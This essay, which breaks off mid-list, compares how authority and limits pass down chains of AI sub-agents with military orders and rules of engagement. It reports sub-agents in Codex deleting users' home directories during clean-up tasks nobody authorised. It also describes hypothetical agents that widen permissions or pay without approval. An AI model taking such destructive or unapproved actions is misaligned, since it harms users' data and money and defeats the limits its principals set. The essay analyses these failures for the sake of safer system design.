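# Keeping delegated authority consistent as tasks pass through chains of AI agents

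## What an agent hands over when it delegates a task

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It can read files, search databases, run commands, send messages or make purchases. It does each of these by calling a *tool*, which is ordinary software that someone has connected to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request from a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. By that definition, looking up an invoice and paying one are both tool calls, though their consequences differ a good deal.

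Developers often split a long task among several agents. A *lead agent* (also called an "orchestrator" or "supervisor") divides the task and gives each part to a *sub-agent*, which does the work and reports back. A sub-agent may in turn pass some of its part to another agent. Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, has this as a standard feature. According to *Subagents*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex can start several specialised agents in parallel, wait for them and merge their results into one response. By default it keeps at most six agent threads open at once, and a sub-agent cannot start its own sub-agents unless the user raises a setting. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The strongest, Sol, came with an "ultra" mode in which, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the system can delegate work to various submodels.

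In any delegation, with or without computers, the *principal* is the person or body whose authority is being used. A *delegate* is anyone or anything that receives authority to act for another, such as a clerk, an infantry company or a sub-agent. The delegates a task passes through form a *chain*, and each step where one delegate passes work to the next is a *handoff*.

### The goal and the authority to pursue it

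A request to a delegate has two parts that are easy to run together. The goal is the result the principal wants. The authority is what the principal permits the delegate to do in order to get it, and it has edges: some actions need approval first, and some information may go only to certain people. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASDRIFT*, a set of 600 office tasks for testing teams of agents, make the separation explicit. They write a user's request as a pair

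$$u = (g, \mathcal{B}), \qquad \mathcal{B} = (\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{S}, \kappa),$$

where $g$ is the goal, with the steps it requires, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the boundary of the user's permission. The boundary consists of the actions the user has reserved ($\mathcal{F}$), the sensitive items and the audience allowed for each ($\mathcal{S}$), and a sentence in plain language that sums up the restriction ($\kappa$). A delegate may copy the authority it received or pass on less of it. It may not create authority, widen it or use it early. Xu and colleagues add a rule that matters a great deal in practice: the fact that a task is ready for its next step, or that all the agents agree on that step, does not amount to permission from the user.

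Proof of an agent's identity does not establish its authority to act. Surapani and colleagues distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request, from *authorization*, which determines whether that party may take a particular action on a particular person's behalf. An agent can hold a valid password or access token and still not be authorized to use it for a given action.

The two parts of a request also tend to be passed on separately. The lead agent describes the goal, and usually the user's restrictions, in the message it writes to the sub-agent, while the software that runs the agents passes down the technical permissions. In Codex these permissions take two forms. The *sandbox* limits which files and network connections a command can reach, and the approval policy, as OpenAI explains, determines when Codex must stop and ask before going beyond those limits. Sub-agents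 inherit the sandbox policy of the session that started them. Codex also reapplies any choices the user has made during the session, even where a sub-agent's own configuration file has different defaults.

A restriction the principal states only in words depends on each agent restating it accurately, while the technical ability to break it can pass down the chain unchanged. I think most problems with delegated authority start with this mismatch.

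### A payment run with three agents

Suppose a finance manager asks a lead agent to prepare the month's vendor payments, up to $50,000 in total, and to pay nothing until the manager approves the batch. The lead agent asks a checking agent to vet the invoices. The checking agent uses a ledger agent, which has access to the company's accounts. The ledger agent can look up purchase orders and delivery records and draft a batch of payments. It can also issue the payments and post them to the books. Partway through, the manager lowers the limit to $30,000 and removes one vendor, a printing firm whose invoices are in dispute.

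Here the manager is the principal and the three agents are delegates. The manager's *grant*, the recorded act of giving authority, covers preparing a batch of up to $50,000. The manager has also set a *limit*, which is something the principal withholds. In this case, the limit is that no payment can be made before approval.

The example is close to one of the tasks Xu and colleagues built. Their agents have to validate pending payments against purchase orders and delivery records, flag anomalies and draft a batch. The user reserves issuing a payment, emailing the vendor a confirmation, changing a payment's status and posting to the general ledger. The agents have tools for both the permitted work and the reserved actions, about eleven per task on average. The pressure to overstep comes from the ordinary tendency to finish a job once it is nearly done, not from anyone tricking the agents.

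Four things can go wrong with the manager's authority on its way down.

The first is a *lost limit*. The lead agent writes to the checking agent, "Validate the vendor invoices and get the batch through, maximum $50,000." This message keeps the goal and the ceiling but drops the ban on paying. A limit can also be weakened. "Get approval where needed" lets the delegate decide whether approval is needed, which the manager did not want to leave open. Xu and colleagues therefore grade a limit at every handoff as preserved, weakened or absent, and in their supervised teams more than seven in ten losses occurred at the first handoff. A lost limit does not always cause harm. If the ledger agent happens to stop at a draft, the manager receives a correct batch and has no sign that the restriction disappeared two steps earlier. Xu and colleagues call such a run a near miss.

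Authority can also grow even when every message is accurate. Suppose the checking agent copies the ban on payment word for word, but the ledger agent runs under an account that can pay any vendor any amount, with a standing instruction to settle whatever the checking agent marks as clean. The "clean" mark then acts as an approval that the manager never gave. This is *widening*, in which a delegate comes to act with more authority than the principal granted. It overlaps with the lost limit, since an agent that never received a restriction will often do more than it should, and Xu and colleagues count widened permissions as a form of weakened limit. The two still seem worth separating because they need different repairs. Better wording might keep a limit from dropping out of a message, but it doesn't reduce the permissions of an account that has too many.

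When the manager changes their mind, the lead agent receives the new ceiling at once. The ledger agent, two handoffs away, is still working from its original instruction and drafts a $46,000 batch that includes the printing firm. No one misquoted anything, and the batch would have been fine an hour earlier. The ledger agent is using *stale authority*, which is authority that the principal has since changed or withdrawn. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats this as a separate problem, called temporal validity, and also asks what should happen to results that agents have already derived under a permission that no longer holds. In the payment run, removing the printing firm from the vendor list would not be enough if its invoices were already in a subtotal that the checking agent still uses.

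The opposite fault is *over-narrowing*, which means passing on too little authority to complete the work the principal asked for. It is easy to mistake for good practice because *narrowing* (called attenuation in the technical literature), or passing on less authority than one holds, is normal and usually desirable. The checking agent, for example, does not need the power to pay anyone. But if the lead agent permits it to read only invoices, it cannot get the delivery records that would show whether the goods arrived, and the batch never reaches the manager. Xu and colleagues attribute over-narrowing to delegating agents that cannot foresee what the work further down the chain will require. In one of their configurations, it blocked 54.5% of the required tool calls that the agents attempted. A blocked step at least tends to be visible. When Codex runs with no one present to answer a request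 for fresh approval, for example, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent agent.

None of these four problems requires an attacker. Much of the security research on agents concerns *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. Tallam argues that even a complete cure for prompt injection would not solve these problems, because they come from the way the system divides its work. Teams change, records of who may see what become outdated, and an agent acting for another agent may carry the first agent's authority, its own, or neither, depending on the system's design. Tallam also describes a problem that the payment run doesn't illustrate, in which an agent combines two sets of data that it is permitted to read and reveals something that neither set would reveal alone.

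### The Codex deletion of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the day after GPT-5.6 was released, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), Shumer was running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Ultra mode. During a clean-up task, a sub-agent assigned to review work reportedly mishandled a reference to the home directory, the folder that holds nearly all of a user's files, and ran a command that deletes a folder and all its contents. It had removed a large part of the files before Shumer stopped it. According to Xu and colleagues, the request had been to clean up one project directory.

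Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex at OpenAI, explained the deletions in a post on 16 July, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Sottiaux wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had full access mode on, with no sandbox and without "auto review", an additional safeguard. In these cases, he wrote, the model tries to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, but "makes an honest mistake and mistakenly deletes $HOME instead".

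Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI traced the behavior to an agent having full file-system access that the user's request had never authorized. Sottiaux's post describes full access as a mode that was switched on, and does not say it was unauthorized. Both descriptions can be true if technical permission is distinguished from authority. The software let the agent touch any file on the machine, but the request concerned one directory. With the sandbox off, only the model's handling of a file path could keep the agent within that directory.

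It is less clear whether the limit was lost in the handoff. Neither account includes the lead agent's message to its sub-agent, so the message may have left out the restriction to one directory, or the sub-agent may have received the restriction and then got the path wrong. Sottiaux's explanation suggests the latter. A second case fits a handoff failure better. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that, according to the developer Joey Kudish, the model finished the task correctly and then began a clean-up that Kudish had never requested. Kudish said that a sub-agent received an incorrect or incomplete path and started deleting files from the home directory. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

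Inherited permissions probably made matters worse. OpenAI's sample configuration for a reviewing agent makes it read-only, which would have prevented a deletion. But if a user chooses full access during the session, Codex also applies that choice to the sub-agents, overriding their configuration files. A reviewer can then erase a disk only because its parent had the power to do so.

Two weeks before the incident, according to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI warned in Sol's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model's release) that the model could go beyond what a user intended and take destructive actions that a task did not call for. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI later instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and added safety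 training. These measures make a mistaken deletion less likely, but none of them, as described there, reduces what a sub-agent inherits.

### Why armed forces know the problem

Armies have passed authority down chains of delegates for far longer than programmers have, and they convey different parts of it in different ways. An *order* is an instruction that a subordinate has a duty to carry out. *Commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. *Rules of engagement* (ROE) are directives on when, where and how the military may use force. In the payment run, the intent would be that legitimate vendors get their money on time and no one else gets paid, and the ban on paying before approval would be one of the rules of engagement.

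The reasons for this machinery are familiar from the manager's case. A senior commander cannot supervise every unit, so each headquarters turns its instructions into more detailed ones for the level below, and each rewrite can drop or alter something. Radio contact fails. When the enemy does something unexpected, a unit that has to ask permission for everything will be too slow, while one that never asks may do serious, irreversible harm. Governments and commanders also change the limits during an operation, and the changes have to reach people already acting on the old ones.

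The comparison with military command has limits. Soldiers train for years in a shared doctrine, so a lieutenant who receives a garbled order can often guess what it meant, and may face a court martial for guessing badly. A ledger agent has no such training and faces no such punishment. However, a company can make its software check every payment against the manager's current instructions before the money moves, while commanders have never been able to check every shot against their orders before it is fired.

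## How military orders pass purpose and limits down the chain

Armies start an operation with an *operation order*, which follows a fixed layout. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), gives the standard as five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Other NATO armies use much the same sequence. Unlike a free-form message, such as the one the lead agent wrote in the payment run, a fixed layout lets readers know where each kind of instruction belongs, so a missing instruction can leave an empty heading that someone may ask about.

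### The five paragraphs

The Modern War Institute's *Fragmentary Order (FRAGO) 02 to Operations Order (OPORD) 25-06* (2025) is a sample order from a research center at West Point, the US Army's academy. In its fictional scenario, the US 4th Infantry Division fights Russian forces for the Suwałki corridor, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian land that joins the Baltic states to the rest of NATO. It amends an earlier order but has text under all five headings.

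The situation paragraph describes the enemy, the friendly forces nearby and the assumptions behind the plan. Here the planners assume that enemy jamming comes in cycles, with lulls of about 9 to 12 minutes, so a unit that finds no lulls knows that part of the plan rests on a wrong assumption. The paragraph also places a Lithuanian scout troop under the operational control of an American tank battalion, 2-66 Armor, "for Hill 47", which limits that authority to a single task.

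The mission paragraph gives a task and the reason for it. The division is to secure the corridor within 36 hours of the start, so that NATO supplies can move again and a Russian army cannot cross a certain line on the map.

Execution is the longest part. It opens with the commander's intent, in this case to "keep the corridor open", then the key tasks and the end state. It then gives the general plan, a task for each subordinate unit, and coordinating instructions that apply to everyone. Most of the explicit prohibitions are in the coordinating instructions. Soldiers must positively identify a target before firing, the rules of engagement are unchanged, and a hospital and a refugee center are on a no-strike list.

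Sustainment covers fuel, ammunition, medical care and recovery of vehicles. Command and signal covers where the headquarters are, who takes over if the commander dies, how to communicate when the usual means fail, and how to tell a genuine message from a false one. It also tells delegates when to go back up the chain by listing the events the commander wants to hear about, such as the loss of Hill 47 or a satellite outage of more than 30 minutes.

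Army planners use the word *constraint* for anything a higher headquarters requires or forbids that limits a subordinate's choices. The sample order has constraints in nearly every part, including a deadline for taking the hill, altitude bands for small drones, boundaries on the map, and a setting that restricts what data allies may share. They are not collected under one heading, so the staff that receives the order has to find and list them itself. Any it misses will probably be left out of the next order down.

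### Why intent reaches two levels down

A subordinate commander turns the task in the higher order into a mission and writes a new order around it. In the sample order, 2-66 Armor must seize Hill 47 so it can cut the enemy's main supply route. The battalion commander would make this the battalion's mission and might tell one company to take the northern slope so the rest can occupy the summit. At each level, the purpose of a task is to support what the level above is trying to do.

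The U.S. Army wants soldiers two echelons below a commander to clearly understand and remember that commander's intent. Suppose the company reaches its slope and finds that the enemy has switched to another road, out of sight of the hill. The company could still carry out its task as written, but its commander can tell from the battalion's purpose that the hill has lost much of its value, and from the division's purpose what might be worth doing instead. A company commander who knew only the battalion's purpose would know that the plan had failed but not what to put in its place, and battalion headquarters might be out of contact.

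For this to work, the intent has to be short. According to the manual, anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Commanders should write it themselves and deliver it in person where they can. The intent also sets the limits within which subordinates may use their own initiative.

Officers do not always include the higher purpose of a mission in their intent statements. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) compares three studies of these statements, including an American one led by the psychologist Gary Klein. Klein's group sorted the contents of 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises into seven categories. Only eight statements gave the higher purpose, while more than a third of the text was details of the plan, which appear elsewhere in an order anyway. Klein suspected that the higher purpose was often missing partly because the exercise had no division or corps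 above the brigades. The rarest category was "anti-goals", the outcomes a commander wants to avoid, and Australian officers in a separate survey also rated it least important. Intent statements are therefore a poor place to look for prohibitions. Armies put those in rules of engagement and coordinating instructions, so an officer who knows only the intent may be unaware of them.

### Mission command

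In *mission command*, a superior states the result and the reason and leaves the method to the subordinate. The approach goes back to Prussia, where reformers realized after Napoleon defeated the army at Jena in 1806 that field commanders often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, held that headquarters should issue only the most essential orders. The German army wrote the approach, called *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

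Moltke's condition was that subordinates understand the purpose of an order, so that they could pursue it even when circumstances forced them to act differently than ordered. Stewart retells the story of a Prussian major who excused a tactical blunder by saying he had followed his superior's direction. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major in the belief that he would "know when not to obey".

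The U.S. Army's version of mission command has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Under disciplined initiative, subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation. If there is time, they then report the change and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from their orders. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, the Army tells them to act, provided they can stay within the commander's intent.

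Commanders still keep some decisions for themselves, and they tighten control when many units have to move in step, as in an air assault, or when the law is unclear. They also remain responsible for how their subordinates use the authority they delegate. Too little control can also cause problems. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, Moshe Dayan gave Israeli brigades so much independence that an entire brigade once looked on while two others fought for an objective.

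Armies also have trouble putting the doctrine into practice. Before the 2019 manual came out, General Stephen Townsend said many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis.

### Orders that contain only the change

A *fragmentary order*, or FRAGO, changes an operation without repeating the full order. According to an Army task sheet hosted by the University of Toledo, it covers only the parts of the original order that have changed, in the same sequence, and a commander may give it aloud or in writing. Neighboring and higher commands are also notified. The format is useful because it is fast. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025) describes junior leaders who have one or two hours to plan after such an order arrives, while short of sleep and unsure about the enemy.

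An order that refers back to an earlier one must be read with it. The Modern War Institute sample is fuller than most, yet it gives the rules of engagement only as "unchanged" and refers to the base order for the succession of command. An officer without the base order could read all five paragraphs and still not know when soldiers may shoot. "Unchanged" can also mislead someone who has missed an amendment. The sample is the second in its series. If the first had changed the rules, a unit that never received it would think the old ones still applied. The number in the title is the main protection, because anyone who has number 02 but not number 01 can tell that an order is missing.

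### The Charge of the Light Brigade

At Balaclava, on 25 October 1854, Lord Lucan, the British cavalry commander, received what was in effect a fragmentary order and did not connect it with the previous one. Lord Raglan, the British commander in the Crimea, was watching the battle from a ridge high above the plain. Lucan was below with his division, which included Lord Cardigan's Light Brigade. A line of low heights separated two valleys. Early that morning, the Russians had driven Ottoman troops out of several small forts on the heights and captured the British guns there.

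Raglan sent Lucan four written orders. In the first he moved the cavalry to the left of the second line of forts. In the second he detached eight squadrons of heavy cavalry to support wavering Ottoman troops near Balaclava. In the third he told the cavalry to advance and "take advantage of any opportunity to recover the Heights", with infantry in support. Versions of this text differ on whether its closing words, about advancing on two fronts, applied to the infantry or the cavalry. Lucan concluded that he should wait for the infantry, and waited for half an hour or more.

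Then Raglan's staff saw the Russians preparing to haul away the captured guns. Raglan gave a fourth order, which General Richard Airey wrote down. The cavalry was to "advance rapidly to the front", follow the enemy and try to stop them "carrying away the guns". Airey added that horse artillery might go along, that French cavalry was on the left, and that the cavalry should act immediately. He did not mention the heights or identify the guns, but after the third order he hardly needed to. Raglan had already made the heights the objective, and the only guns the enemy could be "carrying away" were the ones on top of them.

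Captain Louis Nolan carried the order down to Lucan. By most accounts Raglan called after him that the cavalry was to attack immediately, though the written order did not contain the word "attack". Lucan could not see the forts or the captured guns from where he stood. The guns he knew of were a Russian battery at the far end of the north valley, more than a mile off, with more artillery on the slopes to either side. He objected, and Nolan repeated that Raglan wanted an immediate attack. Lucan asked which guns he meant. By Lucan's account, Nolan pointed toward the end of the valley and said, "There, my lord, is your enemy; there are your guns."

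Lucan passed the order to Cardigan, who said there were Russian guns in front and on both flanks. Lucan answered that Raglan insisted and they had no choice. Of the roughly 670 men who rode down the valley, about 110 died. Nolan was among the first killed, so nobody could ask him where he had meant to point.

Lucan had received the third order, but he had read it as an instruction to wait, and he treated the fourth as a new command instead of a more urgent version of the third. Nolan had seen the ground from Raglan's ridge and could have cleared up the confusion in a sentence. He sent on the urgency, with the stronger verb, but didn't say which place the order meant.

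### Saying it back

No one at Balaclava asked Lucan to explain what he was about to do. Had he said he would charge the battery at the end of the valley, Raglan's messenger could have corrected him. Modern armies routinely ask for such explanations, because acknowledging an order proves only that it arrived. In a *confirmation brief*, given right after the order, subordinates state their understanding of the intent and of their own task. In a *backbrief*, given once they have had time to plan, they explain in their own words how they intend to carry the task out.

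In an exchange of letters from the American Civil War, which the U.S. Army reprints, a subordinate had days to show that he understood his orders. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked for the plan as early as possible. Six days later Sherman sent the plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send any troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted with the others.

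In a backbrief, officers describe the operation they expect. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, tested what happens when events turn out differently, in a study published in *Military Review* in 2000. He studied four battalions (two armored, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry). Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and spent a week turning it into a battalion order. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back.

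Shattuck next gave everyone two reports of situations that the orders had not covered. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged whether the two matched. Sixteen company commanders each responded to both reports, making 32 decisions in total.

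The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the company commanders' 32 decisions, or 53%. Shattuck discounted six of these, which left 11, or 34%. In three of the six, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had approved it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Time served together, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no clear difference. Company commanders whose decisions matched had usually gone back to the written intent, while the others generally had not. Some of the others kept to the original task even though an event elsewhere had put the larger aim at risk. In a few cases, the battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay".

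Stewart objects that Shattuck tested whether subordinates could guess one particular solution, when a commander's intent normally allows several. Shattuck did not ask whether the decisions he rejected fell within that intent. Counting just the three "right lines" cases as matches would raise the score to 14 of 32, or 44%, and some of the other 15 mismatches might also have been acceptable. I find this persuasive. The 34% measures how well a commander can predict a subordinate, not the share of officers who kept to their commander's intent. But poor prediction is still a problem for a principal who has planned around a particular response, even if every delegate stays within bounds. These officers had also briefed their plans back beforehand, so a good backbrief is weak evidence of what someone will do once the plan fails.

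### Commanding AI agents by intent

Military buyers already want to give AI agents orders that are close to mission orders. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a $100 million prize that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in January 2026. The prize was for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

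Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Meaningful Human Command*. Much of the debate about military AI has concerned "meaningful human control", which in their view assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. They argue that as robots become more capable and more numerous, the human role shifts from control to command, where a person sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the outcome, then lets the machine work. They do not claim that machines satisfy the doctrine of mission command. They check its principles one by one, and for a number of them answer "Yes and No", depending on what the machine can do and its role beside people.

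Davidovic sees the danger in the same abilities that let an agent act on a broad instruction. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would set its own sub-goals, reorder them when a new radar track appeared, and decide which sensors to trust and whether it needed more data. A person may still approve a strike, but the agent will already have done much of the interpreting that the approval depends on. Davidovic concludes that agents built on language models cannot justifiably fuse data or manage battles in lethal settings under current and foreseeable conditions. The argument does not extend to every use of agents, and processing a batch of payments is very different from selecting targets. But mission command requires the same initiative and interpretation from a lieutenant, so the case for delegating to an agent in this way depends largely on whether anyone has as good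 a reason to rely on it.

Officers understand each other partly because they share training. Two agents running copies of the same model have more training in common than any two officers, so they may misunderstand each other less, though they are also likely to repeat each other's mistakes. The finance manager has no such common background with the agents.

A commander also relies on having watched a subordinate perform. The nearest equivalent for agents is testing, but Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, find it a weaker basis for trust than it appears. They reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents undermine. For example, an agent that stores memories is a different system a week later, and it may take on sub-agents that nobody tested. Human officers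 also change, but rarely that fast, and they do not take on untested subordinates in the middle of a task. Richard and colleagues think developers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent works within a bounded mission or under constraints that software enforces while it runs.

The threat of a court martial also gives an officer a personal reason to hesitate, but a ledger agent faces no such threat. The military rule that commanders remain responsible carries over, because the person who deploys an agent can answer for what it does. Since this gives only the person a reason to be careful, the practical substitute for the threat of punishment is to make the forbidden act impossible for the agent, or to have software block it until the principal approves.

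Other parts of the doctrine transfer more easily to AI agents. A lead agent can put purpose, task and limits under separate headings, and a sub-agent can restate them before it starts. Shattuck's exercise would also transfer, and would cost far less to run with software than with sixteen officers. A company could give the ledger agent a clean batch, a silent manager and an impatient vendor, then compare what the agent does with what the manager wanted. Unlike Shattuck, the company could separately score whether the agent stayed within its limits.

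I would not carry over the rule about acting when in doubt. It makes sense for an officer whose radio has failed and whose opportunity will be gone in ten minutes. But the ledger agent can usually reach the manager, and a late payment is easier to fix than a wrong one. The agent can use its initiative in matching invoices to delivery records, but it should wait for the manager's answer on whether to pay.

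## How rules of engagement are changed

In the sample order for the Suwałki corridor, the entry for the rules of engagement was just "unchanged". When the rules do change, a headquarters may send the change as a separate message. The rules for real operations are usually secret, so outsiders know the procedure for changing them mainly from teaching material. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes a version that any country can use. Four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote it for a law institute in Sanremo, Italy.

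### Numbered rules

The handbook is built around a menu of numbered rules. Each subject has its own numbered series, such as 23 for warning shots, 24 for disabling fire and 50 for where units may go, and each rule in a series has a letter. Rule A often forbids the activity, and later rules permit parts of it, with blanks for the staff to fill in (which ships, which weapons, whose territory). If no rule on the menu fits, the staff writes a new one under a spare number.

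Under this system, if no rule covers an action, commanders must assume they have no authority for it, apart from self-defense and ordinary rights of navigation. They may narrow the rules for their subordinates but may not let anyone exceed the rules they were given. If a rule is unclear, they must ask about it at once.

A higher commander can also *retain* a rule. The rule appears in everyone's list with a note naming the person who must approve its use. The approval may cover a single case, a period, an area or a mission. It usually comes by the quickest means available, with formal confirmation. The finance manager's ban on paying before approval is the same kind of limit, but with a retained rule, everyone who receives the permission also receives the name of the person to ask.

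### Request, authorization, implementation

Cole and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a fictional fleet that enforces UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from another country, Bravo, harass the fleet, and Bravo lets smugglers use its territorial sea.

The fleet's commander starts with a request message, or ROEREQ. Any commander in the chain may send one asking a superior to add, modify or cancel a rule. The sender must explain why the change is needed and what will happen if it is refused. Here the commander asks for two rules. Rule 20D would allow force, including deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission. Rule 50F would let the fleet enter Bravo's waters to disrupt smuggling. The old rules apply until an answer comes.

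The higher headquarters answers with an authorization message, or ROEAUTH, which can grant or deny the requested rules. In the example, it grants 20D but refuses 50F because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. This message replaces the headquarters' previous list of authorized rules.

The fleet's commander then sends the force an implementation message, or ROEIMP, which replaces the list the ships have been working from. The commander may add guidance or restrictions, or hold back a rule that the headquarters has authorized. A ship's captain may therefore have less authority than the headquarters granted, but not more.

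All three messages have the same five paragraphs: the reasons, the new rules, the rules cancelled, the rules still in force, and remarks. Senders number each type of message in sequence, and requests and authorizations give the full text of every rule. The fourth paragraph must list every rule still in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest message. This makes the messages longer, but an officer who missed the second authorization still has the right rules if they have the third. A fragmentary order, by contrast, has to be read with its base order.

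The samples also show how easily such messages can be miswritten or misread. The first paragraph of the authorization grants rule 20C, which was already in force, and the second grants 20D. An officer who stopped after the first paragraph would think nothing had changed. The sample implementation message has the right rule but the wrong title, "ROEAUTH Serial One", which belongs to the message from the level above. Writing out the rules in full gives some protection, because a reader can check the number against the words, but it can also mislead. The text of rule 50F ends with "is permitted" and appears in both the request and the refusal, so a hurried reader, or a program that searches for the phrase, could mistake either message for a permission.

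### The matrix and the card

Countries in a coalition often have different rules, because their laws and policies differ. Cole and colleagues would rather have them negotiate than settle for whatever the most cautious member allows. Differences that remain go into a matrix, which shows planners who may do what. Part of their sample, for a fleet from four nations, looks like this:

| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
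|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shots | With higher permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disabling fire | With higher permission | No | No | Yes |
| Searching and detaining people | With higher permission | No | No | With higher permission |
| Boarding a ship that does not comply | No | No | No | Yes |
| Boarding against opposition | No | No | No | Only if the threat of resistance is low |

A commander who wants to stop and board a ship whose crew is unwilling has to send one of nation D's ships. The matrix summarizes four separate sets of rules but grants no authority itself, and someone has to update it whenever one of those sets changes.

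Individual soldiers get a card with the main principles on the use of force. It must be short and easy to understand, it must not allow more force than the soldier's national law does, and it does not replace training. The model cards open with a statement in capitals that nothing in the rules limits the right to act in self-defense. They have no serial number or date, so a soldier with two cards could not tell from them which was newer.

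### The American system

The United States keeps one set of rules permanently in force and modifies it for each operation. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a 2020 handbook for American military lawyers, describes the standing rules, which the Pentagon issued in June 2005 and which still applied when the handbook came out. They cover all military operations outside US territory and the air and sea defense of the homeland. Much of the rules' text is secret.

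Under the standing rules, American forces may respond to a *hostile act*, which is an attack or other use of force, or to *hostile intent*, which is the threat of imminent force. If a competent authority declares a group hostile, soldiers may fire on its members without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent, unless those members are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The power to make that declaration is restricted.

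Changes come as *supplemental measures*, which are either permissive or restrictive. Permissive measures authorize a weapon, tactic or operation that is otherwise off limits, and only the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the head of a major command, such as the one for the Middle East) can issue them. Restrictive measures forbid something that commanders could otherwise do, and lower commanders can issue them unless a superior has withheld that power. A commander may use reasonable force, and any available weapon or tactic that doesn't require a permissive measure, without asking first.

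For most purposes, then, the American system allows actions that the rules don't mention, and the Sanremo system doesn't. This difference matters when part of a message is lost. In the payment run, the lead agent's message left out the ban on paying. Under the American default, the ledger agent would then be free to pay. Under the Sanremo default, it would still need express permission, so the missing ban would do no harm, though a missing permission would stop the work.

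A subordinate commander who tightens rules that the Secretary of Defense approved must also notify the Secretary through the chain of command. In the payment run, the lead agent did not notify the manager when it limited the checking agent to reading invoices.

Supplemental measures limit the force used to accomplish a mission, but no superior can use them to take away a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit. An individual soldier's right to self-defense is weaker than the capitals on the Sanremo cards suggest. American rules treat a soldier's self-defense as part of the unit's, so the unit commander may limit it, for instance by ordering soldiers to hold their fire. Defending foreign forces or civilians requires authority from the President or the Secretary of Defense.

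When American self-defense rules appear to conflict with a coalition's, American units refer the question up their chain of command and follow the American rules until they get an answer. This is useful because people who find two sets of rules in conflict need to know which to follow in the meantime.

The system's weakness is that no single document contains all the current rules. A lawyer preparing a briefing has to combine the standing rules, the part on that type of operation, the regional commander's additions, the rules for the mission, and any messages since. The handbook warns that the rules may be "quite fluid" in the first days of an operation, and advises lawyers to make sure they get every new message immediately.

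### Rules as law or rules as drill

Even a perfect message has to be understood by the soldier who acts on it. Martins (1994), an Army major and lawyer, argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* that the American method failed at this step. The paper begins with two opposite mistakes. In Beirut in 1983, Marine sentries hesitated while a truck bomb drove at their barracks. In Somalia ten years later, a soldier killed a fleeing, unarmed man with what the soldier called a warning shot. Martins adds that the soldier's platoon had received no training on the written rules and did not understand them.

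Martins blamed a "legislative model", in which headquarters write rules as a parliament writes statutes. Rules pile up because commanders have far more reasons to add them than to repeal them, and after a change of command, troops may not know which of the old rules still apply. Different headquarters also word the same rule differently. Martins compared the self-defense rules of four units. Three covered an attacker who was about to strike, each in different words, and the fourth mentioned only soldiers who had already come under fire.

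A rifleman cannot take a week to consult a lawyer about the rules, as a business executive can with a question about the tax code, and Army units below brigade level did not have lawyers readily available. Prosecuting soldiers was also a poor way to teach the rules. After several shooting cases in Somalia, soldiers came to believe that any decision to fire could put them on trial, and one Army colonel reported that some were reluctant to shoot back when shot at.

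The deepest problem was memory. Martins cites research which found that people can keep only five to nine items in mind at once and that under stress they fall back on familiar patterns. Soldiers already learned to clear a jammed rifle this way, by drilling six steps under the word SPORTS until they could do them under fire. Martins proposed four standing rules under the word RAMP:

- Return fire with aimed fire.
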